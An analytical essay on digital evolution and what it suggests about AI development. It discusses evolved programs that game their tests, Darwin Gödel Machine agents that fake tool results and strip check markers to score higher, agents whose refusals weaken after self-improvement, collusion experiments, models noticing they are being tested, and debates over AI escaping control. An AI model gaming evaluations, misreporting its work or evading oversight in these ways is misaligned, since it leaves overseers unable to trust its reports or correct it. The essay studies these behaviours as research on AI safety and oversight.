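The same formula shows that an outcome's absence from a few runs is weak evidence that it is unlikely. TerraLingua ran each version of its world five times. If an outcome appears in none of five runs, its chance per run could still be as high as 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If it appears in all five, its chance could be as low as 55%. Even Lenski and colleagues' zero out of 50 allows a chance of nearly 6% per run.

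The published Emergence World results come from a single run, and seeing an outcome once rules out only the possibility that its chance was below 5%. A typical run will also contain something that most other runs would not, because many rare events are possible. If 20 unrelated surprises each have a 5% chance of happening in a run, there is a 64% chance that at least one will happen. A researcher who decides what is interesting after reading the log will often pick one of these rare events.

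The formula assumes independent runs, which are harder to achieve than they sound. Bundy and colleagues had 100 populations for each combination of environment and depth of history, but only ten founders. The populations are plenty for measuring chance, but the founders are a much smaller sample for measuring history. *Digital Red Queen* used 96 runs and 96 starting warriors but only one language model, GPT-4.1 mini. Its results are therefore good evidence about that model but only a sample of one for language models in general.

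### Which features of AI could be convergent

The replays suggest that good candidates for convergence in AI development are features that selection strongly favours, that can be reached by many routes, and whose intermediate steps are also useful. Writing working code seems to meet all three conditions, since customers pay for it, engineers have improved it in many ways, and a system that writes short programs is already worth having. Lower running costs are another plausible candidate. A product's name or the exact format of its prompts is more like genome length in Avida, which ended at different values in populations with different histories.

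It is harder to say whether large language models would appear in most replays. They may resemble citrate use, because they depended on things that arose for other reasons, including the huge amount of text on the internet and fast chips first developed for video games. Without those, researchers might have built systems with similar abilities in another way, or much later.

Rival companies now sell similar chatbots and coding agents, but this is much weaker evidence for convergence than similar results from the same number of independent runs would be. The companies read the same research, hire one another's staff, use similar chips and train their models on overlapping text, so their products may be alike because of copying or shared ancestry.

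There is also no second history of AI to compare with this one. Developers can keep the weights of old models, much as Lenski's laboratory keeps frozen bacteria, and could in principle resume training from a model several years old. But they could not recreate the conditions in which it was first developed, because researchers now know which ideas worked and newer training text describes them. Thomas Ray made a similar point about biology when he told O'Neill that digital evolution could not predict what humans will evolve into, because that would require modelling the whole planet.

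Researchers can still replay smaller parts of AI development. A company could train the same model several times with different random numbers, or restart a search for better agents from the same scaffold. Zhang and colleagues, for example, ran the Darwin Gödel Machine three times on Polyglot, and the runs ended with similar scores. Comparing the best scaffold from each run would show whether the runs also arrived at similar designs or reached similar scores in different ways, as the Core War programs did.

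## Evolved systems that pass the test and miss its purpose

Two systems can reach the same high score even if one solved the problem and the other exploited a flaw in how the experimenter measured success. Selection depends only on the score, so the computer copies both.

Evolution often produces programs that exploit flaws in a test rather than solve the intended problem, because the exploits are easier to find. Suppose one mutation in 100,000 makes a program solve the problem, and one in 1,000 makes it exploit a flaw that earns the same score. The first program to reach that score then has a 99% chance of exploiting the flaw. Genuine solutions that appear later score no higher, so selection doesn't favor them.

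In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Lehman, Clune and colleagues collected 32 stories of evolution surprising the people who ran it, many of them about systems that passed a test but missed its purpose. They picked the stories from 90 submissions, so the collection can't show how common such cases are. But they think the most common surprise in the field is probably a mismatch between what experimenters meant to select for and what they selected for.

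### Falling creatures, deleted files and programs that play dead

When Karl Sims first tried to evolve walking, he scored each virtual creature by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or snake-like movements. Instead, the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, which briefly gave them a high speed. Some added a somersault. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before he rewarded movement.

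GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolving its code, scores each candidate by the tests it passes. In one evaluation, the tests for a sorting program checked whether the numbers it returned were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which contains no numbers out of order. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave every candidate a perfect score. Selection stopped working because all the scores were equal, so it did not favour the candidate that had deleted the files.

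In a study that went wrong more subtly, Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted networks to learn during their lives which objects were food and which were poison, so they changed which was which every generation. But they always alternated food and poison. The evolved networks ignored almost everything they sensed and did the opposite of whatever had last earned a reward. Randomising the order solved the problem.

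Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators, wanted to study how programs evolve to withstand harmful mutations. To do that, he had to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, Avida paused and measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant was faster than its parent, Avida deleted it. Copying rates stayed level at first, as he expected, but then began to rise.

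Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers, and that programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those numbers. The test eliminated mutants that copied themselves faster everywhere, but mutants that copied themselves faster only outside the test survived and outcompeted the rest of the population.

He next gave the test environment random inputs like those in the normal environment. This helped, but copying rates still rose, because programs evolved to sometimes skip the tasks that sped up their copying. For example, a mutant might perform such a task at random half the time and copy itself twice as fast when it did. It would have a 50% chance of passing the test and avoiding deletion. If it passed, it would copy itself 1.5 times as fast as its parent on average. Avida tested programs only when they mutated, so exact copies of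 the mutant would keep this advantage without being tested again.

Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each lineage and eliminating any program that would have outpaced its ancestors. Programs could then no longer gain by behaving differently in a separate test.

### Selection without intent

Mutation produced many variants of Ofria's programs. His test removed the fast ones that showed their speed and left the fast ones that did not. This is not deception in the ordinary sense, which means acting to give someone a false belief and requires some idea of what they believe. Avida programs are short lists of instructions that contain no representation of anyone's beliefs.

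One way to look for intent is to change the test and see how quickly the behaviour adjusts. A person who is hiding something can respond to a new test the first time they see it. Evolved programs need more rounds of mutation and selection to respond, unless their existing code happens to suit the new test.

Intent is harder to rule out in the Darwin Gödel Machine, where a language model writes the changes. Zhang and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was given a very long text, it sometimes faked using a tool. In one log, it wrote a command to run a project's tests and then a report that all six had passed, although it had run nothing. This behaviour did not evolve during the run, because the language model never changed. But when the researchers used the system to search for scaffolds that would prevent it, the search produced another cheat.

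To detect fake tool calls, the scaffold added markers to the log whenever an agent really used a tool. If the markers appeared in Claude's own text, Claude was imitating a tool call. Agents could score up to 2 points, averaged over three programming problems. After 150 rounds, one agent had scored 1.67 by legitimate means, which included removing made-up tool results from the text. Another had scored 2.0 after only two changes to the first agent, without solving the problem, because it had stopped writing the markers that the check looked for.

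The agents had instructions to leave the markers alone, but they could not see the checking code, and a comment in the edited code describes only a switch to a more structured format. The edit could have been a careless tidy-up or a deliberate way round the check, and it would have earned the same score either way. However, Zhang and colleagues report that such cheats were more common when agents could see the checking code. This suggests that the language model sometimes used what it knew about a check to get round it, which no Avida program could do.

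### More search, wrong target

Lo and Zhao use the missing markers to illustrate their Theorem 5, which covers agent-directed evolution when the evaluator has the wrong target. The theorem uses their earlier two-action model, where f is the fraction of a lineage that takes the first action.

Suppose the best f has moved from 0.4 to 0.6, but the evaluator's target is 0.7. As the lineage moves towards 0.7, its growth regret (the growth it loses by not having the best f) looks different to the evaluator than it really is:

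| f | Regret according to the evaluator | True regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.184 | 0.081 |
| 0.5 | 0.082 | 0.020 |
| 0.6 | 0.022 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.023 |

The evaluator records steady progress, but the lineage's true regret falls only until f reaches 0.6 and then rises. It still ends below its starting value, though with a target of 0.3 it would rise to 0.192, more than twice that value.

Under the theorem's first part, regret measured by the evaluator falls at the same long-run rate as it would with the right target. Making more variants raises this rate. Under the second part, the lineage's true regret settles at a value above zero (0.023 in this example). Making more variants brings the lineage to that value sooner but doesn't lower it.

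The third part covers the whole population, including a lineage that already has the right f and keeps it. The evaluator's judgment doesn't affect how many offspring an individual leaves, so this lineage grows faster and eventually takes over. If it starts as one individual in 10,000, it needs about 400 generations to reach half the population. With a target of 0.61 instead of 0.7, it would need about 44,000 generations, though the error would do very little harm in the meantime.

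Selection on real outcomes therefore corrects the population by replacing the misguided lineage, which never recovers. This result depends on the strong assumptions that the evaluator's error never changes, that every variant moves towards the evaluator's target, and that some member of the population already has the right behaviour for selection to spread. The correction also requires independent feedback, which the Darwin Gödel Machine lacks because the same score measures progress and determines which agents are likely to become parents.

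The "right" behaviour in this model is whatever leaves the most descendants, which may not be what an experimenter wants. In Ofria's experiment, selection on real outcomes caused the problem. The programs that got past his test spread because they copied themselves faster.

### Misevolution

A system can also get worse in ways its score doesn't measure, without exploiting any flaw in the test. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for such side effects in LLM agents that change their own model, memory, tools or workflow. They call the harmful ones misevolution.

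For two of these routes, they gave agents requests for harmful code before and after the agents had improved themselves on ordinary programming tasks. They then tried adding a short safety instruction:

| What changed | Measure | Before | After | After, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Attacks that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
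| Workflow | Requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Attacks that succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The workflow experiment is the closest to evolution as defined here, because a search program tried different workflows over 20 rounds and the researchers kept the one that scored best on programming problems. This workflow generated three answers and combined them into one. For harmful requests, the combining step could favour the most detailed answer, such as working malicious code over a harmless imitation, and the programming score did not penalise this.

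The memory experiment is better described as learning. A single agent, running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, spent three rounds on programming problems and summarised what had worked. The researchers then added the summaries to its prompt. Adding unrelated text of the same length instead would help show whether the content of the summaries weakened the agent's refusals or a longer prompt was enough.

In another test, Shao and colleagues wrote records of past cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, and showed them to seven leading models. In more than 60% of 40 new cases, models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated what had earned good results in the records, even though it harmed the user or the business. In one case, the agent reassured a person who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. Without the records, no model did anything unsafe. Because the researchers wrote the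 records, the test shows that misleading experience can lead to unsafe behavior, but not how often agents would accumulate such experience.

In a simulation of 100 customer-service rounds, an agent behaved safely until some time between rounds 50 and 60, when it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60, its behaviour on the test cases had suddenly become much less safe. Models that retrained themselves on their own coding tasks became less safe gradually, even when the tasks contained nothing openly harmful. Extra safety training raised one such model's share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

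The tool results are weaker evidence of change because they include no comparison with earlier versions of the agents. Across eight models, agents that made a tool for one task and then faced a similar but riskier task acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average, with GPT-4o the worst at 76%. These figures show that the agents wrote or used tools carelessly.

Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) distinguish local failures from inherited ones in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*. A failure is local if an agent gets round a permission check once and keeps no record of how it did so. It becomes inherited if the agent stores the trick as a reusable skill, earns a high score with it and passes it on to later versions. They add that similar failures in several descendants don't prove inheritance, because the failures may have some other common cause.

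Gong and colleagues suggest making security checks part of selection, so that unsafe changes never enter the lineage. That should stop the failures the checks can detect. But Ofria's test was this kind of check, and it selected programs that could pass it without having the property he wanted. A second check that isn't used in selection would help show when this is happening.

### The Alignment Tipping Process

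*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) studied whether rewards for a bad habit can undo a model's training. The models' weights stayed fixed, and each prompt included a record of earlier decisions and rewards. In the first experiment, an agent could solve a maths problem directly, which deducted 0.2 units from its reward, or use a coding tool, which deducted 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 units on easy problems and 5 on hard ones. Using the tool was therefore worthwhile only if it raised the chance of a correct answer by about 42 percentage points on an easy problem or 10 on a hard one.

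The researchers gave agents up to five rounds of easy problems and then tested them on hard ones. They used a small model, Qwen3-4B, and two versions of it trained further to use the tool. One learned from pairs of better and worse responses (DPO), and the other from rewards for correct answers and tool use (GRPO).

| Model | Tool use on hard problems, before | After five rounds | Accuracy on hard problems, before | After five rounds |
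|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| With DPO | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| With GRPO | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |

These agents did not exploit a flaw in the score. At the experiment's own prices, the GRPO version's average earnings on a hard problem fell from about 2.47 units to 1.97. It had carried over a habit that raised earnings on easy problems but not on hard ones. The decline was fairly gradual. Accuracy fluctuated between rounds, so it is uncertain whether the specially trained versions ended up below the ordinary one.

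The second experiment had a clearer reason for a tipping point. Eight agents chose at the same time whether to collude. If enough did, each colluder's capital grew by 20%. Otherwise it shrank by 20%. The other agents kept what they had. All the agents then saw each other's choices and the outcome.

When success required four colluders, untrained agents chose to collude 76.8% of the time, compared with 57.1% after DPO and 35.7% after GRPO. Colluding benefits an agent on average if the chance of success is above one half. If the GRPO agents decided independently, at least three of the other seven would join a colluder about 48% of the time, so these groups were already close to that threshold. Collusion then increased over three rounds when two or four colluders were enough, but early failures discouraged it when six or eight were needed.

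The agents had no offspring in either experiment, so these are cases of learning and imitation. They matter for evolution because a later version of an agent could inherit the record. A lineage would then pass on habits that suited its earlier tasks, even if nobody had selected for them.

### Trained models that notice the test

Training a single model can produce the same mismatch. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earned the reward, so a model can come to exploit a flawed test for much the same reason as an evolved program. The main difference is in how they handle a new test. An Avida program can react only in ways its code already allows, while a language model has trained on text about AI and how people test it, and can infer from a task's details that it is probably a test.

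Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, worked with OpenAI to train models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule (*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, September 2025). In the reasoning they wrote before acting, the models often mentioned that the situation looked like a test. The researchers found evidence that this awareness itself made covert actions less common, so some of the improvement they measured after training may disappear outside tests.

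This resembles Ofria's programs, which also behaved differently in the test environment. But his programs evolved their response because he deleted the fast ones that lacked it. A model may recognise tests because of what it has read, because training rewarded good behaviour mainly in situations that looked like tests, or both. Comparing versions saved at different stages of training could help separate these explanations. If the gap between behaviour in obvious tests and in realistic tasks widened during training, training would be a likely cause.

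Cheating also makes a trained model's score hard to interpret. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes in 50% of attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR found that its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it counted attempts in which the model cheated. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, of which 45 succeed without cheating, 15 succeed by cheating and 40 fail. Its success rate is 60% if the cheating attempts count as successes, 45% if they count as failures, and 53% if they are left out.

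In an evolving population, correcting a cheating agent's score is not enough, because the agent may already have descendants that inherited its way of cheating. The experimenter also has to find and remove those descendants. The Darwin Gödel Machine makes this easier by recording each agent's parent.

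## Whether real AI development is Darwinian

Programs in Tierra evolved into parasites, and Ofria's programs evolved to hide their speed, because variants with those traits left more copies. Such results apply to commercial AI only if it changes in a similar way. AI systems come in versions, and developers copy some more than others. Researchers disagree about whether that is enough for selection to make AI systems selfish.

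### From competition to selfish traits

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that real AI development is Darwinian. According to the paper, companies and armed forces that use AI well will tend to beat those that don't, so competition will push them to let AI make more decisions and to remove human checks that slow it down.

Hendrycks then argues that AI systems meet Lewontin's three conditions. They vary because different users want different agents, and they differ in fitness because users adopt some more than others. For heredity, which he calls retention, he requires only that new systems resemble earlier ones. A model trained from scratch meets this condition if its developers reuse an earlier model's design or data, as does a model that imitates a rival's product.

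Hendrycks's next premise is that selection will outweigh developers' good intentions. If one company builds scrupulous agents, another can build less scrupulous ones and take its customers. He sees signs of this in the history of AI. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, in the 2010s, learned several games by playing against itself, which made it stronger and more versatile but much harder to understand.

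Finally, Hendrycks argues that selection favours selfish traits, meaning behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. An agent instructed not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one instructed never to break it, so it will sometimes earn more for its owner. An agent that is hard to switch off will probably stay in use longer. Among animals, selection can favour altruism towards relatives or partners who help in return. Hendrycks expects neither kind of altruism to protect people, because advanced AI systems would have little in common with humans and would eventually not need them.

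The premises about competition and Lewontin's conditions are fairly safe. The one about selfishness is harder to assess because the definition is so broad. Hendrycks counts an AI system as selfish if it automates a task and leaves people jobless, which would make the power loom selfish too. Deception and power-seeking are more alarming, but they can't be predicted from Lewontin's conditions without some account of what users reward. Developers gave up transparency for performance when they moved from Deep Blue to AlphaZero, which is a real loss, but it does not show that the newer programs are selfish.

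### Domesticated AI

The most detailed reply is *The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich. They agree that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding meets them too. They argue that Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly enough to include breeding, then draws a conclusion that holds only when nobody is doing the selecting.

They use a framework from a 2009 book by Godfrey-Smith, in which a process can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. Their comparison looks roughly like this:

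| | Clearest Darwinian cases | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Often large, sometimes a new design from scratch |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From many sources, including competitors |
| Source of changes | Copying errors and recombination | At least partly deliberate |
| Who selects | Nobody | Developers, customers and regulators |

Boudry and Friederich put most weight on who does the selecting. Biologists usually call animals domesticated if people control their reproduction, and feral if they escape and breed by themselves. By this criterion, today's AI systems are domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop and release. Breeders can also select against selfishness. Many dogs are meek and obedient because people killed aggressive ones or did not breed from them. But domesticated AI can still be dangerous, since an army may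 want lethal AI, just as some breeders wanted fighting dogs.

Hendrycks anticipated this objection in an appendix. He argues that a company under pressure chooses whatever keeps it competitive, which may not be what it would prefer, so the distinction between artificial and natural selection matters little. Boudry and Friederich answer that competition can make a technology safer. Airlines, for example, compete for passengers who care a great deal about safety, and the security failures revealed by the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich also credit regulation and liability laws with making airlines safer.

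Flying is a favourable example, because crashes are public and passengers suffer much of the harm. An AI adviser that flatters its users may get better ratings than an honest one, and the users may never find out how the flattery harmed them. Breeders can select only for traits they can observe. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that engineers understand AI systems less well than aircraft, but note that breeders managed for centuries without knowing genetics. They also report that those breeders sometimes produced poisonous potatoes.

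They also argue that an AI system that hides selfish aims from its developers must already have them, so deception cannot explain where the aims came from. That is a fair reply to stories about scheming AI, but selection can produce concealment without any aims, as it did in Ofria's programs. They see no compelling reason to expect AI systems to become slightly more deceptive with each generation while developers fail to respond. Whether that could happen depends on how good the developers' tests are, not on how "Darwinian" is defined.

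### When competition rewards carelessness

Hendrycks expects competition to erode safety, while Boudry and Friederich think it need not. Models of AI races show that either view can be right, depending on the conditions. These models use evolutionary game theory, in which players copy the strategies of more successful players. The heritable unit is a developer's safety policy, and the AI systems themselves do not evolve.

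The baseline model, by The Anh Han and colleagues, appears in *To regulate or not* (2019). Developers race to dominate some field of AI, and each either follows safety precautions or ignores them. Precautions cost money and slow the work down. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) gives the payoffs for one round between two developers. They share a market worth b in proportion to their speed. A safe developer pays a cost c and works at speed 1, while an unsafe one pays nothing and works at a higher speed, s:

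| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer earns | b/2 − c | b/(s + 1) − c |
| Unsafe developer earns | sb/(s + 1) | b/2 |

If b is 12, c is 1 and s is 2, two safe developers earn 5 each and two unsafe ones earn 6 each. When a safe developer meets an unsafe one, the safe one earns 3 and the unsafe one 8. So far, carelessness always pays. But in the baseline model, an unsafe developer may also suffer a disaster and lose what it has earned. Its average earnings are then the figures above multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster:

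| Chance of disaster | Unsafe developer earns against a safe rival (a safe one earns 5) | Unsafe developer earns against an unsafe rival (a safe one earns 3) | Strategy that spreads | Strategy that pays more if everyone adopts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.2 | 5.4 | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 25% | 6.0 | 4.5 | Unsafe | Safe |
| 60% | 3.2 | 2.4 | Safe | Safe |

If the chance of disaster is 25%, an unsafe developer earns more than a safe one whether its rival is safe or unsafe, so others copy it. Once all developers are unsafe, each earns 4.5, but each would earn 5 if all were safe. Hendrycks worries about this case. If the chance of disaster is 60%, competition favours safety.

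*Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) distinguishes the same three situations and concludes that only the middle one needs regulation. Punishing every unsafe developer would also hold back useful innovation where the risk is low. Punishing only developers who break a promise to be safe avoids this and still greatly reduces unsafe behaviour where it is harmful.

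A large prize for finishing first increases the incentive to neglect safety. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) describes a race of W rounds for a prize B. If B is 100 and W is 20, two safe developers split the prize, which adds 2.5 per round to what each earns. An unsafe developer facing a safe one finishes in 10 rounds and takes the whole prize, which adds 10 per round. Against a safe rival, being unsafe is then more profitable until the chance of disaster reaches 58%, compared with 37.5% without the prize.

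The 2026 review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* criticizes existing models for focusing on winner-take-all races, which AI development need not be. In the baseline model, a disaster also hurts only the developer that ignored precautions. If outsiders bore the whole loss, it would not affect developers' earnings, and carelessness would spread however high the risk. The review suggests that many of the worst risks from advanced AI may fall first on its developers and their immediate users, which would give developers some reason to be careful. Whether carelessness spreads depends heavily on how much of the damage developers would bear, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

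### Breeding for intelligence

*Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, distinguishes breeder scenarios from ecosystem scenarios. It appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026. Boudry responded with an essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, which he later condensed into a commentary for the journal. Both sides agree that uncontrolled evolution differs from breeding and would be dangerous, but they disagree about how close it is and how safe breeding is in the meantime.

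Müller and colleagues doubt that domestication is a reassuring comparison. Farmers selected for traits such as the taste of milk, which do not help an animal evade its owner, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability, the advantage that lets humans control other species. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, concludes that selection for intelligence will make AI systems more likely to deceive people and escape control.

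Boudry replies that chess programs have far surpassed every human player without becoming harder to control. He is right that ability alone does not give a system a motive. But a chess program can only choose moves on a board, so it is weak evidence of how agents that can run code and spend money would behave.

The two sides also draw opposite conclusions from borrowing between lineages. Boudry and Friederich think it makes AI development less Darwinian, while Müller and colleagues see it as a danger, according to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*. Bacteria can acquire antibiotic resistance by taking genes from other lineages, without needing the right mutation to arise in their own, and AI systems might take useful code in a similar way. Borrowing could therefore make AI development less Darwinian but also faster and harder to control.

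Müller and colleagues consider the Darwin Gödel Machine a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry objects that people chose its benchmarks. He is right about this, because benchmark scores determined which agents were likely to become parents.

Boudry concedes more about what would happen after an escape. Müller and colleagues warn that any imperfect method of control selects for variants that can evade it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Boudry accepts this, but expects a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has lasted decades without a catastrophe. The comparison is weaker than it looks because that arms race has so far been mostly between human programmers. Most computer viruses do not mutate when they copy themselves, and Boudry and Friederich themselves list them as a marginal case of evolution for that reason.

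In *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry added that developers can judge complex AI systems only by their outward behaviour, so tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. If a model fails catastrophically once in 100,000 uses, 10,000 tests have about a 90% chance of finding no such failure, but ten million uses would produce about 100. Boudry answered in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders have always selected on outward traits. That is true, but a breeder who misjudges a dog has one dangerous dog, while a company can run millions of copies of a model it has misjudged.

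In their reply, Müller and colleagues also appeal to the precautionary principle. Because some experts consider the collapse of human society possible, they want regulation before the evidence is complete. Boudry objects that the principle ignores the benefits people lose by waiting. One of his examples is the suspension of the AstraZeneca vaccine over blood clots, which COVID caused far more often. He accepts that a principle limited to irreversible catastrophes may be reasonable. Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, and Boudry supports their proposal to ban the release of agents that can do so.

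Boudry argues that language models do not deceive in the biological sense, because whether a deployed model fools anyone does not affect its future copying. This may be true of a single conversation, but developers use ratings and tests to decide which behaviour to reinforce and which versions to release. If misleading answers raise those scores, the versions that give them will do better. Boudry notes that companies retrain models when they find deception, but this does not correct deception they miss.

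### Family trees of two million models

Another disagreement concerns models with open weights, which anyone can download and change. Müller and colleagues argue that when many users, hobbyists and competitors select the models, the result is closer to ecology than to farming. Boudry compares this process to the breeding of medieval crops by thousands of farmers without a central plan. He adds that breeders with different tastes make it less likely that all AI systems will become the same selfish type.

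Data from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, help test these claims. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected records of 1.86 million models and reconstructed their family trees. Most of their analysis covers fine-tuned models, which developers make by training an existing model further for a particular use. Some lineages are nearly 40 generations long.

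Some models are copied far more than others. One family, descended from an IBM language model, had 147 members over five generations. The original model had 18 direct descendants, and only two of those had descendants of their own. But a model may have many descendants simply because it came out at the right time, so unequal copying alone does not amount to selection.

Laufer and colleagues compared the descriptions attached to models, which list details such as the licence, languages and task. They did not compare weights, although fine-tuned models start from their parents' weights. Descriptions were more alike within families than between random pairs of models, so there is some heredity. But siblings' descriptions were more like each other than like their parent's.

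Random mutation would make siblings less similar to each other than to their parent. If each child independently changes a random fifth of its traits, it keeps 80% of its parent's traits, but two siblings share only about 64%. Siblings can match each other on a given trait more often than they match their parent only if more than half of them differ from the parent, many in the same way. For example, if 80% of the children have the same change and the rest keep the parent's trait, 68% of sibling pairs match, compared with 20% of parent-child pairs.

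Across the whole dataset, only 15% of children had a different licence from their parent, and 23% had a different task. The resemblance between siblings therefore probably comes mostly from other parts of the description. Some of it may come from record-keeping, since every fine-tuned model has a tag naming its parent, which siblings share and the parent lacks. Large families also have a large effect on the average, because a model with 500 children contributes 124,750 pairs of siblings.

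The changes that did occur had clear directions:

| Trait | Usual change from parent to child |
|---|---|
| Licence | From commercial or restrictive to permissive, or to licences that require derivatives to stay open |
| Languages | From many to a few, usually including English |
| Task | From basic processing of text or speech to generating text or images, then to classification and reinforcement learning |
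| Documentation | About half as long, and more often written by software |

Laufer and colleagues ordered the 20 most common licences so that 84% of licence changes went in the same direction. They suggest that markets and developers' habits favour openness, sometimes despite the parent model's legal terms.

This is good evidence of directed change but not of selection. The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites to show that Darwinian reasoning applies outside biology, separates the two. If z is a parent's trait, w its number of offspring, w̄ the average of w, and Δz the average difference between its offspring and itself, then

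change in the average trait = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

The first term measures selection and is positive when parents with more of the trait leave more offspring. The second term measures changes between parent and child.

If half of all models have permissive licences and every model leaves ten offspring, the permissive share rises from 50% to 60% without any selection when a fifth of the restrictive models' offspring switch to a permissive licence. The share also rises to 60% if no offspring switch but permissive models leave 15 offspring each and restrictive models leave 10, and that rise is entirely due to selection. The drifts that Laufer and colleagues report come from switching, as in the first case. Researchers could look for selection in the same dataset by checking whether permissive models leave more descendants than otherwise similar restrictive ones.

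The result also complicates Hendrycks's argument. When he states Lewontin's conditions precisely, he requires that parents pass on traits without "developmental bias", a tendency for offspring to differ from their parents in a particular direction. The traits in these descriptions show this bias strongly. Because his conditions are sufficient but not necessary, selection may still be at work, but he would need to show it directly in this case.

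The licence changes partly support Müller and colleagues on the question of control. Google's Gemma licence forbids certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a derived model to include the same terms. Yet when people changed the licence on Gemma's descendants, they most often chose one without such terms. Users can therefore drop restrictions that the first developer wanted to keep, at least on paper. Many people made these changes, mostly in the same direction, which weakens Boudry's argument that having many breeders makes convergence unlikely. But the changes were human choices, and a permissive licence is not a selfish trait.

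The family trees are less tangled than Boudry and Friederich's account might suggest, because merges, which combine the weights of several models, are much rarer than fine-tuning. But the trees leave out methods and data that developers borrow without recording it, and Hugging Face has no records of how companies develop their closed models.

### Who produces the variation

In June 2026, Anthropic, one of those companies, said that its model Claude writes 80% of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The article also reports that human review has become the bottleneck. The 80% is Anthropic's own figure, and it doesn't measure how much Claude contributes to the ideas behind the code.

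Claude supplies more of the variation, while people still do much of the selecting. This does not make the process more Darwinian on Boudry and Friederich's scale, because a model's changes can be as deliberate as an engineer's. They expect even AI systems that improved themselves without people to plan their development rather than leave it to blind selection.

The time spent on review may matter more than Claude's share of the code. If writing code takes 60% of a project's time and review takes 40%, making the writing ten times faster cuts the total time to 46% of the original. Review then takes up 87% of the remaining time, so nearly all further gains must come from faster review. A company in a race would be tempted to let AI systems do the reviewing as well.

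Such a company would still set the goals, but a model would decide which changes met them, so the company would be neither a breeder in the usual sense nor an ecosystem. If the reviewing model missed the same faults as the model that wrote the code, those faults would pass from version to version.

### Measuring the move from breeder to ecosystem

Rana and Singh want regulators to ask whether an AI system can become a lineage, as well as how capable it is. They propose five properties to assess, which some of the populations already described have in different combinations:

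| Property | Tierra's programs | Darwin Gödel Machine | Models on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creates new copies by itself | Yes | Yes, within a run that people start | No, people make them |
| Passes on changes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Has a source of variation | Copying errors | Language models rewriting code | People training and merging models |
| Is under selection | Competition for memory and processor time | Benchmark scores | Probably, through users' choices |
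| Has access to the outside world | No | Limited to its tools | Depends on the user |

The number of these properties a system has would be a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Tierra's programs have four but are harmless because they cannot affect anything outside the simulation. A system with all five might still be under firm control if a person had to approve every copy.

Rana and Singh would require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records of prompts, memories, tools and merged models, and to be able to revoke any variant. They would also ban unsupervised deployment. These rules are clear but do not specify how much variation or heredity is too much. Lineage records would at least let regulators track the share of new versions that no person had approved. If that share kept rising, people would be losing control over reproduction, even if the systems had not yet developed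 selfish traits.

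## When a simulated result carries over to real AI

A result from Tierra or Avida may not hold for commercial AI development, even if that development meets Lewontin's conditions. External validity is the degree to which a simulated result also holds in the real system that researchers want to learn about. Parke (2014), in *Experiments, simulations, and epistemic privilege*, calls that system the target and the one researchers study directly the object. An Avida population can be the object for several targets, including bacteria, evolution in general and the AI industry, and a result may hold for one but not another.

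### Whether a digital run is an experiment

Many people who work with digital organisms regard their runs as experiments on evolution itself. Canino-Koning, Wiser and Ofria (2019), in *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration*, argue that Avida programs undergo natural selection rather than imitate it, and that nobody arranges the outcome in advance. *Introduction to digital evolution* points out that nobody calls evolution in plants a simulation of evolution in animals.

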